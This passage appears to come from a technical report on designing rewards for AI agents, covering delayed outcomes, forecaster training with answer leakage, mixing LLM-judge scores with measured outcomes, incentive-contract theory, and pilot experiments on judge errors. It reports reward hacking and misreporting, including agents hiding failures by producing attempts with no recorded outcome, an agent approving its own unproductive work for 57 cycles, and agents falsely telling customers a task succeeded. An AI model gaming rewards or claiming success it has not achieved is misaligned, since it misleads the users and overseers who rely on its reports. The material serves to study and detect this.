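An agent may take fifty steps to produce a page and receive a single reward a week later. In group-based training like the four-attempt example earlier, every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a careless edit in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the good ones. Over many attempts, the careless edit should also appear in failures, but distinguishing it from the good edits takes a lot of data.

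Treating the whole sequence as a single choice quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten steps with three options each give 59,049 sequences. Gao, Meng and Blanchet (2026), in *Seeking Disagreement*, instead estimate a reward for each step so that the estimates add up approximately to the delayed outcome. They combine a flexible model, which is unreliable with little data, with simpler models that learn faster but may be wrong. As data accumulate, the weight can move towards the flexible model. In a simulated advertising problem, this worked substantially better than learning directly from the delayed outcome. The results were noisier in a simulated maze. Because the step rewards are estimates, an agent could learn to exploit their errors.

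When several agents contribute, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose one agent rewrites the page and another rewrites the advertisements. With neither change, 5.0 per cent of visitors register. The new page alone gives 5.4 per cent, the new advertisements alone give 5.2, and both together give 6.0. The page therefore adds 0.4 points with the old advertisements and 0.8 with the new ones. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of making the changes, which gives the page 0.6 points and the advertisements 0.4. To calculate this, the owner has to test all four combinations, each with enough visitors to estimate its registration rate reliably.

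Outside causes are often larger than anything an agent does. Sign-ups may jump because of a holiday, a news story or a competitor's price rise, and an agent that happened to edit the page that week would receive the reward. The remedy is a randomised comparison. The owner assigns each visitor to the old or the new page by the equivalent of a coin toss and rewards the difference between them:

R = (sign-up rate on the new page) − (sign-up rate on the old page)

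A holiday raises both rates, so comparing them cancels out much of its effect. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many advertisements listeners heard, and researchers checked adjustment methods against its result. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, even with detailed data about the listeners.

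### Missing and rare outcomes

Suppose the owner surveys customers after three months and uses their satisfaction as the reward. The people who disliked the service have left and don't reply, so a page that drives away 40 unhappy customers out of 100 may get an excellent score from the other 60. Short experiments have a related problem, since they over-represent heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

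If developers discard attempts that have no recorded outcome, an agent can learn to produce such attempts when it expects to fail, as happened at the coding company Cursor. It is safer to decide at the start which customers or attempts to count, and then score all of them. For example, the owner could count a customer who has left as a failure, and a developer could give an attempt with no valid result the lowest reward.

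Rare outcomes need far more data. If a new page raises the share of visitors who report fraud from 1.0 to 1.5 per thousand, a 50% increase, the formula above requires about 78,000 visitors per version to detect the change. In training, nearly every attempt would have no reports, so the agent would learn almost nothing about fraud. Developers can penalise a more common warning sign, such as complaints, but this is another surrogate. For severe harms, prohibiting the behaviour with an executable check is usually better than waiting until enough people have been harmed to measure the effect.

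### A changing world and the cost of experiments

Outcome data also goes out of date. When the image-sharing site Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose 7 per cent at first, but the effect later fell to 2.5 per cent. A service's users and a team's experiment designs also change over time. Sigerson and colleagues note that a surrogate learned from old notification experiments can stop working for newer ones. Developers can ignore the first few days of data, give more weight to recent results, and keep a group of users on the old version for comparison, but each of these reduces the amount of usable data.

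An agent's mistakes also hurt real people. Microsoft once deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results to measure the effect. These users worked harder to find what they wanted, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Reinforcement learning needs many bad attempts as well as good ones, and a bad attempt at medical advice or lending could do serious harm.

The usual protections are to run executable checks first, try new behaviour in simulation, expose a small share of users and stop as soon as something goes wrong. But exposing fewer users makes outcome measurements noisier. If only 1 per cent of the owner's 1,000 daily visitors see the new page, it takes about eight and a half years for 31,000 people to see it. Stopping bad experiments early also leaves few long-run records of harmful changes, so the owner has little evidence about whether a surrogate would detect one.

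### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Forecasting avoids several of these difficulties. A developer can take a question such as whether a bill passed by March, show a model only what was known in January, and score its forecast immediately because the answer is already on record. The forecast doesn't affect the event, so nobody has to work out what the agent caused, and a bad forecast in training harms no one.

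The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

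The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Lower scores are better, and if *q* is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of 100 per cent.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small, 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. They collected 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and later added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorise the answers.

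The best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. It was still well behind Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.151.

The training was nearly ruined by a common method that divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes two forecasts, 95 and 99 per cent, for the kind of event that happens nine times in ten. The bolder forecast scores better by 0.0024 if the event happens and worse by 0.0776 if it doesn't, so the more cautious forecast is better on average. But with only two forecasts in the group, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The bolder forecast then gets +1 nine times out of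 ten, which pushes the model towards certainty.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the figure was 7.9 per cent, but the model sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for this and for missing explanations, so the final reward included automated judgements of the text even though the domain had clear outcomes.

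Later work has produced larger improvements. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger scored 0.211. Another AI model used later news, which the forecaster could not see, to decide how each generated question had turned out. It did not see the forecasts, so the forecaster had no way to persuade it. The researchers discarded questions that this model couldn't resolve with confidence, which may have removed some of the more ambiguous events.

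In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. The lower cost is a clear gain, but a difference of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be noise. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent.

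### Answers that leak from the data

Training a forecaster on questions about past events removes the delay but creates a new way to game the reward. If the answer is in the forecaster's memory or search results, training rewards it for finding the answer rather than for forecasting. The previous section's condition that an agent must not be able to write to the record of outcomes must therefore extend to reading it.

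A model may remember events from its original training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore separates questions resolved before the model's training cutoff from those resolved afterwards, and adjusts for difficulty, for example by using the crowd's forecast at the time. An unusually low error on the older questions suggests recall. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably tell whether something they know dates from before or after the forecast. Its method checks the date of each factual claim in the model's reasoning and makes the model try again without the claims that fail.

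Search results can leak answers too. *TEMPO* (2026) found that retrieval with strict date filters often made leakage worse, because it still returned later material closely related to the question. Its training method cut leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used market prices as the correct answers and found that 8 of 1,024 news summaries contained the price or a figure close to it. That was too few to explain its results, but an agent that chooses its own searches could learn to look for pages that contain the price.

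Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Among questions collected in June about whether something will happen by December, the ones already resolved are mostly those where the event has happened, so a model could do well by answering "yes". To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they collected the data. They also started all their test forecasts after the last training question had been resolved, and used another model to look for news articles with the wrong date.

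The surest protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents this way for eight consecutive days, scoring forecasts as results came in, and accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. But this brings back the delay, so developers may be tempted to reuse resolved questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that with enough repetition models drift towards forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent, probably a sign that they have stopped reasoning about the evidence.

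Resolved records are much less useful for training an agent that acts than for training a forecaster. An old question can score any new forecast, because the event would have turned out the same way whatever the forecast was. The web service's logs record only how visitors responded to pages they saw, so they contain no outcome for a page the agent has just written. The owner could train a model on the logs to predict the new page's sign-ups, but that model would be another judge, and the agent could learn to exploit its mistakes.

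## Calculating how much weight outcomes should get over time

A developer who has a quick but biased judge and a slow but noisy outcome can combine them in one reward:

R = (1 − w) × J + w × O

Here *J* is the judge reward, *O* is the outcome reward and *w* is the outcome weight. The best value of *w* depends on how wrong the judge is and how much outcome data the developer has, and both change during training.

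The two rewards need the same units. Suppose judge scores for different sign-up pages range from 0.2 to 0.9, while registration rates range from 0.04 to 0.06. At *w* = 0.5, the judge score can change *R* by 0.35 and the outcome by only 0.01, so differences in *R* still come almost entirely from the judge. One solution is to convert each judge score into a predicted registration rate, using past pages with known results. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) makes this kind of conversion with a fitted curve that never falls as the score rises. The curve can also account for the response's length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality.

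### The weight that minimises error

Suppose the judge's prediction for a page differs from the true registration rate by *b*, with negligible noise. The outcome is the average over *n* visitors. It is right on average, and its variance is *s²*/*n*, where *s²* is the variance between individual visitors. The expected squared error of the mixed reward is then

(1 − w)² b² + w² s²/n

Raising *w* reduces the first term, which comes from the judge's bias, and increases the second, which comes from chance. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

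w = b² / (b² + s²/n)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of the formula that allows for noise in the biased source. If the judge's scores vary at random, independently of the outcomes, the formula adds their variance to *b²* in both places, which gives outcomes more weight.

For a sign-up rate of 5 per cent, *s²* is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the judge is off by 1 percentage point and 100 people visit the page, *w* is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000475), or about 0.17. The table gives the weight for other cases.

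| Visitors | Judge off by 0.5 points | Off by 1 point | Off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The judge and the outcome get equal weight when the judge's bias equals the outcome's standard error (the typical size of its chance error). If the bias is 1 point, this happens at 475 visitors. With 1,000 visitors, the typical error is 1 point for the judge alone, 0.69 for the outcome alone and 0.57 for the best mixture. With 10,000 visitors, adding the judge to the outcome hardly reduces the error.

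These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumptions behind them. The error *b* is better understood as the typical size of an error that varies unpredictably from page to page, because if the judge overrated every page by the same known amount, the developer could subtract it.

The formula also holds only if the outcome measures what the owner wants. Suppose registrations differ from that by a typical amount *d*, unrelated to the judge's errors. The best weight is then *b²* / (*b²* + *d²* + *s²*/*n*). If *b* and *d* are both 1 point, *w* never exceeds 0.5, however many people visit. A weight close to 1 makes sense only if the outcome is much closer to the goal than the judge is.

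The formula gives the most accurate score for a single page, but training may call for a higher weight on outcomes, because chance errors tend to cancel out across pages while a consistent bias does not. If an agent produces 100 similar pages with 100 visitors each, training draws on about 10,000 visitors in total. That would justify a weight of 0.95, whereas the formula gives each page 0.17. The formula suits a gate better, because a gate uses each count only once.

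Shang and colleagues showed that some judge errors also do little harm to training, and that a few even help. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues more broadly that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It tests whether a judge's agreement with a better judge predicts the trained model's performance, but does not establish which errors cause damage. A developer should therefore treat *b* as a warning sign and check what the trained agent achieves.

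### When the weight should rise and fall

The outcome weight should rise as results accumulate. Chou's method for Netflix experiments similarly moves weight from engagement to retention as the sample grows. The outcome weight should also rise if training makes the judge less accurate, which can happen when the agent learns what the judge overvalues. With 100 visitors per page, the best weight rises from 0.17 to 0.65 when the judge's error increases from 1 to 3 points, even without new outcomes.

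The weight on outcomes should fall when old outcomes stop being relevant. Suppose the owner has data from 10,000 visitors, but a competitor cuts its prices and only the latest 1,000 visitors reflect the new market. The best weight drops from 0.95 to 0.68 if the judge is off by 1 point.

If the world changes gradually, the owner can discount old data instead. Suppose each day's results count for 90 per cent as much as the next day's. The effective sample then levels off at 19 times the daily traffic, since (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19. For a site with 100 visitors a day, the effective sample never exceeds 1,900 visitors, and *w* levels off at 0.80.

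A change in the agent is harder to deal with, because it can also make the judge's track record outdated. Landesberg and Narayan point out that a judge's bias can shift even if the tasks stay the same, because a new version of the agent writes in a different style. Lowering *w* would then give more influence to a judge that nobody has checked on the new behaviour. It is safer to pause or slow training, collect fresh outcomes and audit the judge again.

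### Estimating the judge's error

An audit compares the judge's predictions with known outcomes. The raw differences overstate the judge's error because they include chance variation in the outcomes. Suppose the owner has 200 past pages with 1,000 visitors each, and the squared difference between prediction and registration rate averages 1.475 squared percentage points. Chance accounts for *s²*/*n*, or 0.475, of this. Subtracting it leaves 1, and the square root gives the judge's typical error, about 1 percentage point.

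Estimating *b* separately for each new page works much less well. With 100 visitors, the registration rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to detect a judge error of 1 point. Oberst and colleagues show that when the two sources are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the quantity of interest. In one of their simulations, a method that set the weight from the observed difference beat the unbiased estimate alone only while the bias was below about two standard errors. Most methods did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to matter but still hard to detect. No method can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias.

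Pooling many past pages gives a better estimate but assumes that the next pages will resemble them. Landesberg and Narayan test this assumption by collecting a few true results for each new version of a model and checking whether the judge's scores, once converted to the outcome scale, still have an average error of zero. If they don't, the developer refits the conversion or stops reporting absolute scores for that version.

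They tried this on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. The conversion worked for three new versions but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated by 0.31 on average. With true results for only 5 per cent of cases, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99 per cent of the time. However, the "true results" came from GPT-5, a stronger AI model, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can be calibrated to an expensive one. Calibrating to real outcomes would involve delay and much more noise.

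An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a judge overrates pages with testimonials by 3 points and underrates an equal number of other pages by 3 points, its average error is zero, but it will often prefer the wrong page. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures bias separately for different groups of answers and levels of the judge's confidence, and reports the largest error for each group. Measuring bias this way requires more data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that choosing how many calibration cases to take from each type of response can make the final estimate more precise.

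The audit should include some randomly chosen cases. If the owner publishes only the pages the judge approves, there will be no outcomes for good pages it wrongly rejects. As with surrogates, the audit should also cover the agent's latest work during training, especially its highest-scoring pages.

### Correcting a judge instead of reducing its weight

An audit can directly remove the judge's bias from an estimate of an agent's average performance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. The simplest, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score over a large set of cases and subtracts its average error on a small random set with known results.

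Suppose a judge predicts that 70 per cent of 10,000 code changes will still be in use after a month. The developer follows up 200 of them. The judge also predicted 70 per cent for these, but only 60 per cent were still in use. Subtracting the 10-point error gives an estimate of 60 per cent for all 10,000.

In this example the follow-up alone gives the estimate of 60 per cent, and the judge only makes it more precise. If the judge recognises 90 per cent of the changes that survive and 60 per cent of those that don't, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points using the 200 follow-ups alone and 3.3 with the simple correction. A tuned correction, which scales the judge's contribution down to 56 per cent, reduces the standard error to 2.9 points, about the same as following up another 80 changes would.

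This correction helps training much less, because an error shared by every attempt usually cancels out there anyway. The errors that vary between attempts remain, and those are the ones an agent can exploit.

### Choosing what triggers a change in the weight

The simplest schedule changes the weight after a set number of training steps. For example, *w* could rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 1,000 updates. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes a related schedule for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that learned to divide work among sub-agents. Its reward was

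R = task performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished sub-tasks

The developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The two bonuses helped the model begin to use sub-agents, but if they had stayed, the model could have earned them by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful. The public report does not give the exact schedule.

A schedule based on steps is easy to run, but it depends on guesses made before training. If the website gets a tenth of the expected traffic, the weight will rise before there are enough outcomes to justify it.

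A schedule based on the number of outcomes avoids that mistake but does not respond when the judge gets worse. If the judge's error grew from 1 to 3 points, as in the example above, *w* would stay at 0.17 instead of rising to 0.65.

Measuring the judge's error takes more work, and the measurement can be wrong or late. If outcomes take a month to arrive, an audit reflects the agent as it was a month ago. A small audit can also make the weight jump by chance. A reasonable compromise is to recalculate *w* after each audit but limit each change, perhaps to 0.1. The developer can also limit the number of updates between audits, so that the agent doesn't change too much before the next one.

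Developers have little established practice to follow. Zhang reviewed 84 papers, systems and other sources on training teams of agents, and found that developers had tuned every mixture of rewards by hand. None of the schedules relied on measuring whether the agent still needed the extra rewards. Outside that field, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) adjusts the weights of several reasoning rewards according to how well the model currently performs each subtask. This shows that weights can be adjusted during training based on measurements, but the paper measures the model's skill, and a schedule for *w* would need to measure the judge's error.

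Developers should record *J* and *O* separately whatever schedule they use. Suppose the judge predicts a registration rate of 8 per cent for a page and the actual rate is 5 per cent. Even with the same page and the same results, the mixed reward falls from 7.4 at *w* = 0.2 to 5.6 at *w* = 0.8, so someone watching only the total would think the agent had got worse.

### Noisy and distorted measures in incentive contracts

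Economists have studied a similar choice in deciding how to pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who can observe only imperfect measures of the results. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. If the tasks don't affect one another, the best commission rate is

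α = B / (1 + r C σ²)

where *B* is the value of extra effort to the employer, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *C* is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and *σ²* is the noise in the measure. If *B*, *r* and *C* are all 1, the rate is 0.5 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.2 when it is 4. This supports giving noisy outcomes a low weight at first.

A precise measure can also deserve a low weight if tasks compete for the worker's effort. For example, paying teachers for test scores may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when workers can shift effort freely between tasks and an essential task can't be measured, the best commission on the other task may be zero, even if the employer measures it perfectly. A fixed wage works in their model because people do some work without a bonus. The parallel with AI is incomplete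 here, since a model that receives the same reward for everything learns nothing.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what serves the employer's goal, while risk comes from noise. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use a model in which the best commission rate for a single period is

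α = |f| |g| cos φ / (|g|² + r σ²)

The list *f* contains the effect of each kind of effort on the goal, and *g* contains the effect of each kind on the measure. The vertical bars denote the length of each list as a vector, and *φ* is the angle between the two vectors. The angle is zero when the measure rewards each kind of effort in proportion to its effect on the goal.

Suppose an owner cares equally about making a page attractive and explaining the price honestly, so *f* = (1, 1). A noiseless judge scores only attractiveness, so *g* = (1, 0). In this model, even the best contract based on the judge achieves only half the possible value. A noisy outcome that responds to both qualities achieves a share of 2 / (2 + *rσ²*), which beats the judge when *rσ²* is below 2. More data reduces the noise and brings this share closer to 1, but it does not correct the judge's distortion.

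An AI model is not averse to uncertain income, so *r*, which measures risk aversion, has no direct equivalent in training. Noise still slows learning and makes more experiments necessary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that their argument does not depend on risk aversion.

Raising the weight of a badly distorted outcome can make matters worse. *misaligned agents* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers, concludes that stronger incentives on a poorly measured part of the job increase gaming and waste. An owner whose sign-up count includes many fake accounts should therefore correct the count before giving it more weight.

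Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI agents. For each quality that people care about, they calculate a distortion index:

D = λ (r / v) + (1 − λ)

In this formula, *r* is the quality's weight in the reward, *v* is its true importance, and *λ* is how much the reward, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose attractiveness and honest pricing each have a true importance of 0.5, the reward gives attractiveness a weight of 1 and ignores pricing, and *λ* is 0.8. The index is then 1.8 for attractiveness and 0.2 for honest pricing, so the model predicts that the agent will put too much effort into attractiveness and too little into honest pricing. A developer could calculate this before training, but would have to estimate *v* and *λ*.

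Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because combinations of tools create new ways to do a job badly. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools create at least 210. Their model assumes that each quality needs its own evaluation effort. A broad outcome such as customer retention may avoid part of this effort, because it depends on many qualities that nobody has listed. But when retention falls, an evaluator can't tell from that number alone which quality caused the drop.

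### Gates and caps

In a weighted sum, a high judge score can make up for a poor outcome. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and *w* is 0.5. A page with a perfect judge score and an outcome of 0 gets 0.5. A page with a judge score of 0.4 and an outcome of 0.5 gets only 0.45.

A gate prevents this by paying the judge reward only if the outcome reaches a minimum:

R = J if O ≥ c, otherwise 0

The page with no registrations now gets nothing. Zhang describes two systems for training agents, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that apply a similar condition to tool use. An agent gets credit for its tool calls only if they contribute to success at the whole task, so making many pointless calls no longer benefits it.

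Gates work badly when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a page needs at least 5 registrations from 100 visitors to pass. A page with a true registration rate of 4 per cent passes 37 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 6 per cent fails 28 per cent of the time. With 1,000 visitors and a minimum of 50 registrations, both error rates fall below 10 per cent. A gate can also stop the agent from learning early on if none of its attempts pass. A developer could start with a low minimum and raise it as the agent improves and more outcomes arrive.

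The judge or an executable check can also act as the gate, with the outcome as the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work in economics gives some support to such fixed rules. They find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure and reward.

A cap limits how much an agent can gain from a proxy. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested caps by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely each reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either proxy alone improved a separate evaluation score up to a turning point, which the paper calls the proxy point, and then made it worse.

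They then trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour while bringing each proxy reward to its proxy point. Each proxy's weight rose when its reward was below that point and fell when it was above. In the strictest version, the weight could become negative, which penalised the model for exceeding the proxy point. This version had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of one that required the proxies only to reach their proxy points. A version that maximised the proxies below a ceiling was less stable and scored lower.

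The targets had to be fairly accurate, since moving them 10 per cent up or down reduced performance. The best pair also differed from the two turning points the researchers found separately, so the targets depended on each other. Finding the targets required repeated access to the evaluation score, which was an average of other automatic text measures rather than a human judgement. The owner of the sign-up page would need real registrations to find the judge score beyond which pages stop improving, and would have to check again as the agent changed.

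A cap can also protect an outcome reward. If genuine sign-ups have never exceeded 12 per cent of a page's visitors, the owner could give no extra reward for sign-up rates above 15 per cent. An agent that created thousands of fake accounts would then earn no more than one that built an exceptionally good page. But it would still earn the maximum, so the owner would also need a check that rejects fake accounts.

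## Experiments that compare judges with measured outcomes

To set the outcome weight, a developer has to know how often the judge is wrong and how much its mistakes matter. Researchers have studied this in simulated websites, shops, phones and customer-service desks, where they can compare the judge's verdicts with a program's record of what happened. Most of these records come from executable checks or simulations rather than real-world outcomes. They are good evidence of how judges go wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often a judge would go wrong in a particular business.

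### Three gates for the same agent

Park and Choi asked one agent to raise sign-ups on a small website and varied only the gate that accepted or rejected its edits. The self-report gate accepted an edit if the agent had changed the files and explained why this would help. The judge gate used a stronger AI model's verdict. The outcome gate accepted an edit only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs of six cycles, with one edit per cycle, for a total of 18 edits. The system undid every rejected edit and gave the agent feedback before its next attempt.

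A simulator calculated sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether the page had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of steps a visitor had to complete, and the length of the text. It used the same simulated visitors throughout a run, so sign-ups could not change by chance.

To test the judge fairly, the researchers instructed it to demand evidence, reject by default, and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier without helping. They showed it everything except the sign-up numbers.

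The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits would raise sign-ups, but 10 of the 18 edits under each gate did not. The table shows how the gates handled them. Sign-up figures are averages over three runs, and the starting figure was 33.3.

| Gate | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits rejected | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
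| Judge | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups more than doubled under all three gates because the agent fixed obvious faults in the original site early on. After that, the choice of gate affected the results. In one run with the self-report gate, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 47 by removing two unnecessary steps, to 95 by writing a better headline with a clear call to action, and to 104 by removing a verification step. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a named testimonial, which lowered sign-ups by 6, 1 and 6 respectively. The gate accepted all six edits, and the run ended at 91 sign-ups.

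The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits because the change looked clean and seemed to make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. It also accepted a short line about other customers above the button, which reduced sign-ups by 10. All four unhelpful edits it accepted lowered sign-ups.

One of the three helpful edits the judge rejected was the removal of email confirmation. If that edit counts as harmful, the judge accepted 4 of 11 harmful edits and rejected 2 of 7 helpful ones. This record is slightly better but still poor for a judge that decides which edits go through.

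With the outcome gate, the agent also saw how many sign-ups each edit had gained or lost, so it might have done better simply because it learned more from each attempt. To test this, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the agent saw only whether the gate had accepted each edit. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Runs ranged from 104 to 122 without the sign-up changes and from 92 to 130 with them. Three runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the extra information, but the gate worked well without it.

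### The same judge on a task with visible success

On the control task, the judge could see from the page whether an edit had met more of the five requirements. The share of its accepted edits that did not help fell from 44 per cent to zero. The self-report gate still accepted every edit, and half of them achieved nothing. A separate judge that checks the page against a list of requirements can therefore be reliable even when the agent's own claims are not.

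The judge needed complete information to do this well. In an earlier version of the experiment, it read shortened files and did not see exactly what had changed, and 17 per cent of the edits it accepted on the control task were unproductive. These errors disappeared once the researchers gave it the missing information, but its mistakes about sign-ups remained.

### Limits of the sign-up experiment

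This was a small pilot with one agent, one judge and three runs per gate. The same sign-up count decided which edits the outcome gate accepted and whether those decisions were right, so the gate's error rate was zero by definition and its accepted edits could never lower sign-ups. The more informative results are the judge's errors and the number of sign-ups reached with each gate.

The judge's error rate depends on the simulator's formula. If testimonials had raised simulated sign-ups, some of the decisions counted as mistakes would have been correct. Park and Choi defend their formula by pointing out that plausible ideas often fail in real online experiments too. That makes the direction of the result believable, but a real judge's error rate could be much higher or lower.

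The simulator also made the outcome gate unrealistically easy to apply, because its responses were immediate and free of noise. On a real site with few visitors, a gate that accepted every apparent increase would make many mistakes.

The researchers also changed their definition of an error. They had planned to count only accepted edits with exactly zero effect. By that definition, no gate made any errors on the sign-up task, because all the unhelpful edits that were accepted lowered sign-ups. They widened the definition to include harmful edits and reported results under both definitions. The change is sensible, but the main comparison was not quite the one they had planned.

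Nobody trained a model in this experiment, so it can't show what an agent would learn from thousands of rewards. It also used a narrow metric, which rewarded removing email confirmation.

Park and Choi began this work after watching an agent run a consumer web service for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent judged its own progress by whether it had found a new way to analyse the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. After the reward changed to real outcomes, checked by a separate program, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous service with no comparison group, and the reported improvement is in the agent's behaviour rather than in use of the service.

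### Judges can miss evidence that is in front of them

The judge of the sign-up page lacked the information it needed, but judges can also fail when the text contains useful evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show that it has not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none.

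The main dataset had 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, with agents built on eight families of AI models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures, or about 36 per cent. This share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long chains of reasoning, but it tended to use them to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

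False success made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was fixed. The lower rate suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, although the telecoms tasks may have differed in other ways.

Advani then tested whether five AI models, given five kinds of instructions, could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best combination of model and instructions reached only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on this. Confident wording made the judges more likely to believe that a task was complete, whether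 or not it was.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained classifiers on the words and short phrases in conversations with known results, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. If staff could review 10 per cent of conversations, the ones a classifier selected would include 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. The text therefore contained evidence of false success, and the classifiers learned to find it from the recorded results.

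The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, where coding agents used personal apps for tasks such as shopping and payments. These agents recorded whether they thought they had succeeded, so no polite closing message could mislead a judge. After Advani excluded agent designs that always reported success, agents still claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 remaining failures. A classifier that saw only the sequence of actions scored 0.95 at separating these false successes from failures where agents did not claim success, while the best judge scored 0.54. Typical false successes contained many actions that read data and few that changed anything.

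Most of the judges in this study were older models, such as GPT-4o, and current models may do better. When a classifier trained on airline conversations was tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.69 or below. At the 10 per cent review rate, half of its warnings were false alarms. Rewriting honest admissions of failure to sound confident changed about 20 to 25 per cent of the verdicts, for classifiers and judges alike. A classifier like this can help staff decide which conversations to review, but it would be risky to use as a reward, because an agent could learn to avoid the phrases linked to failure.

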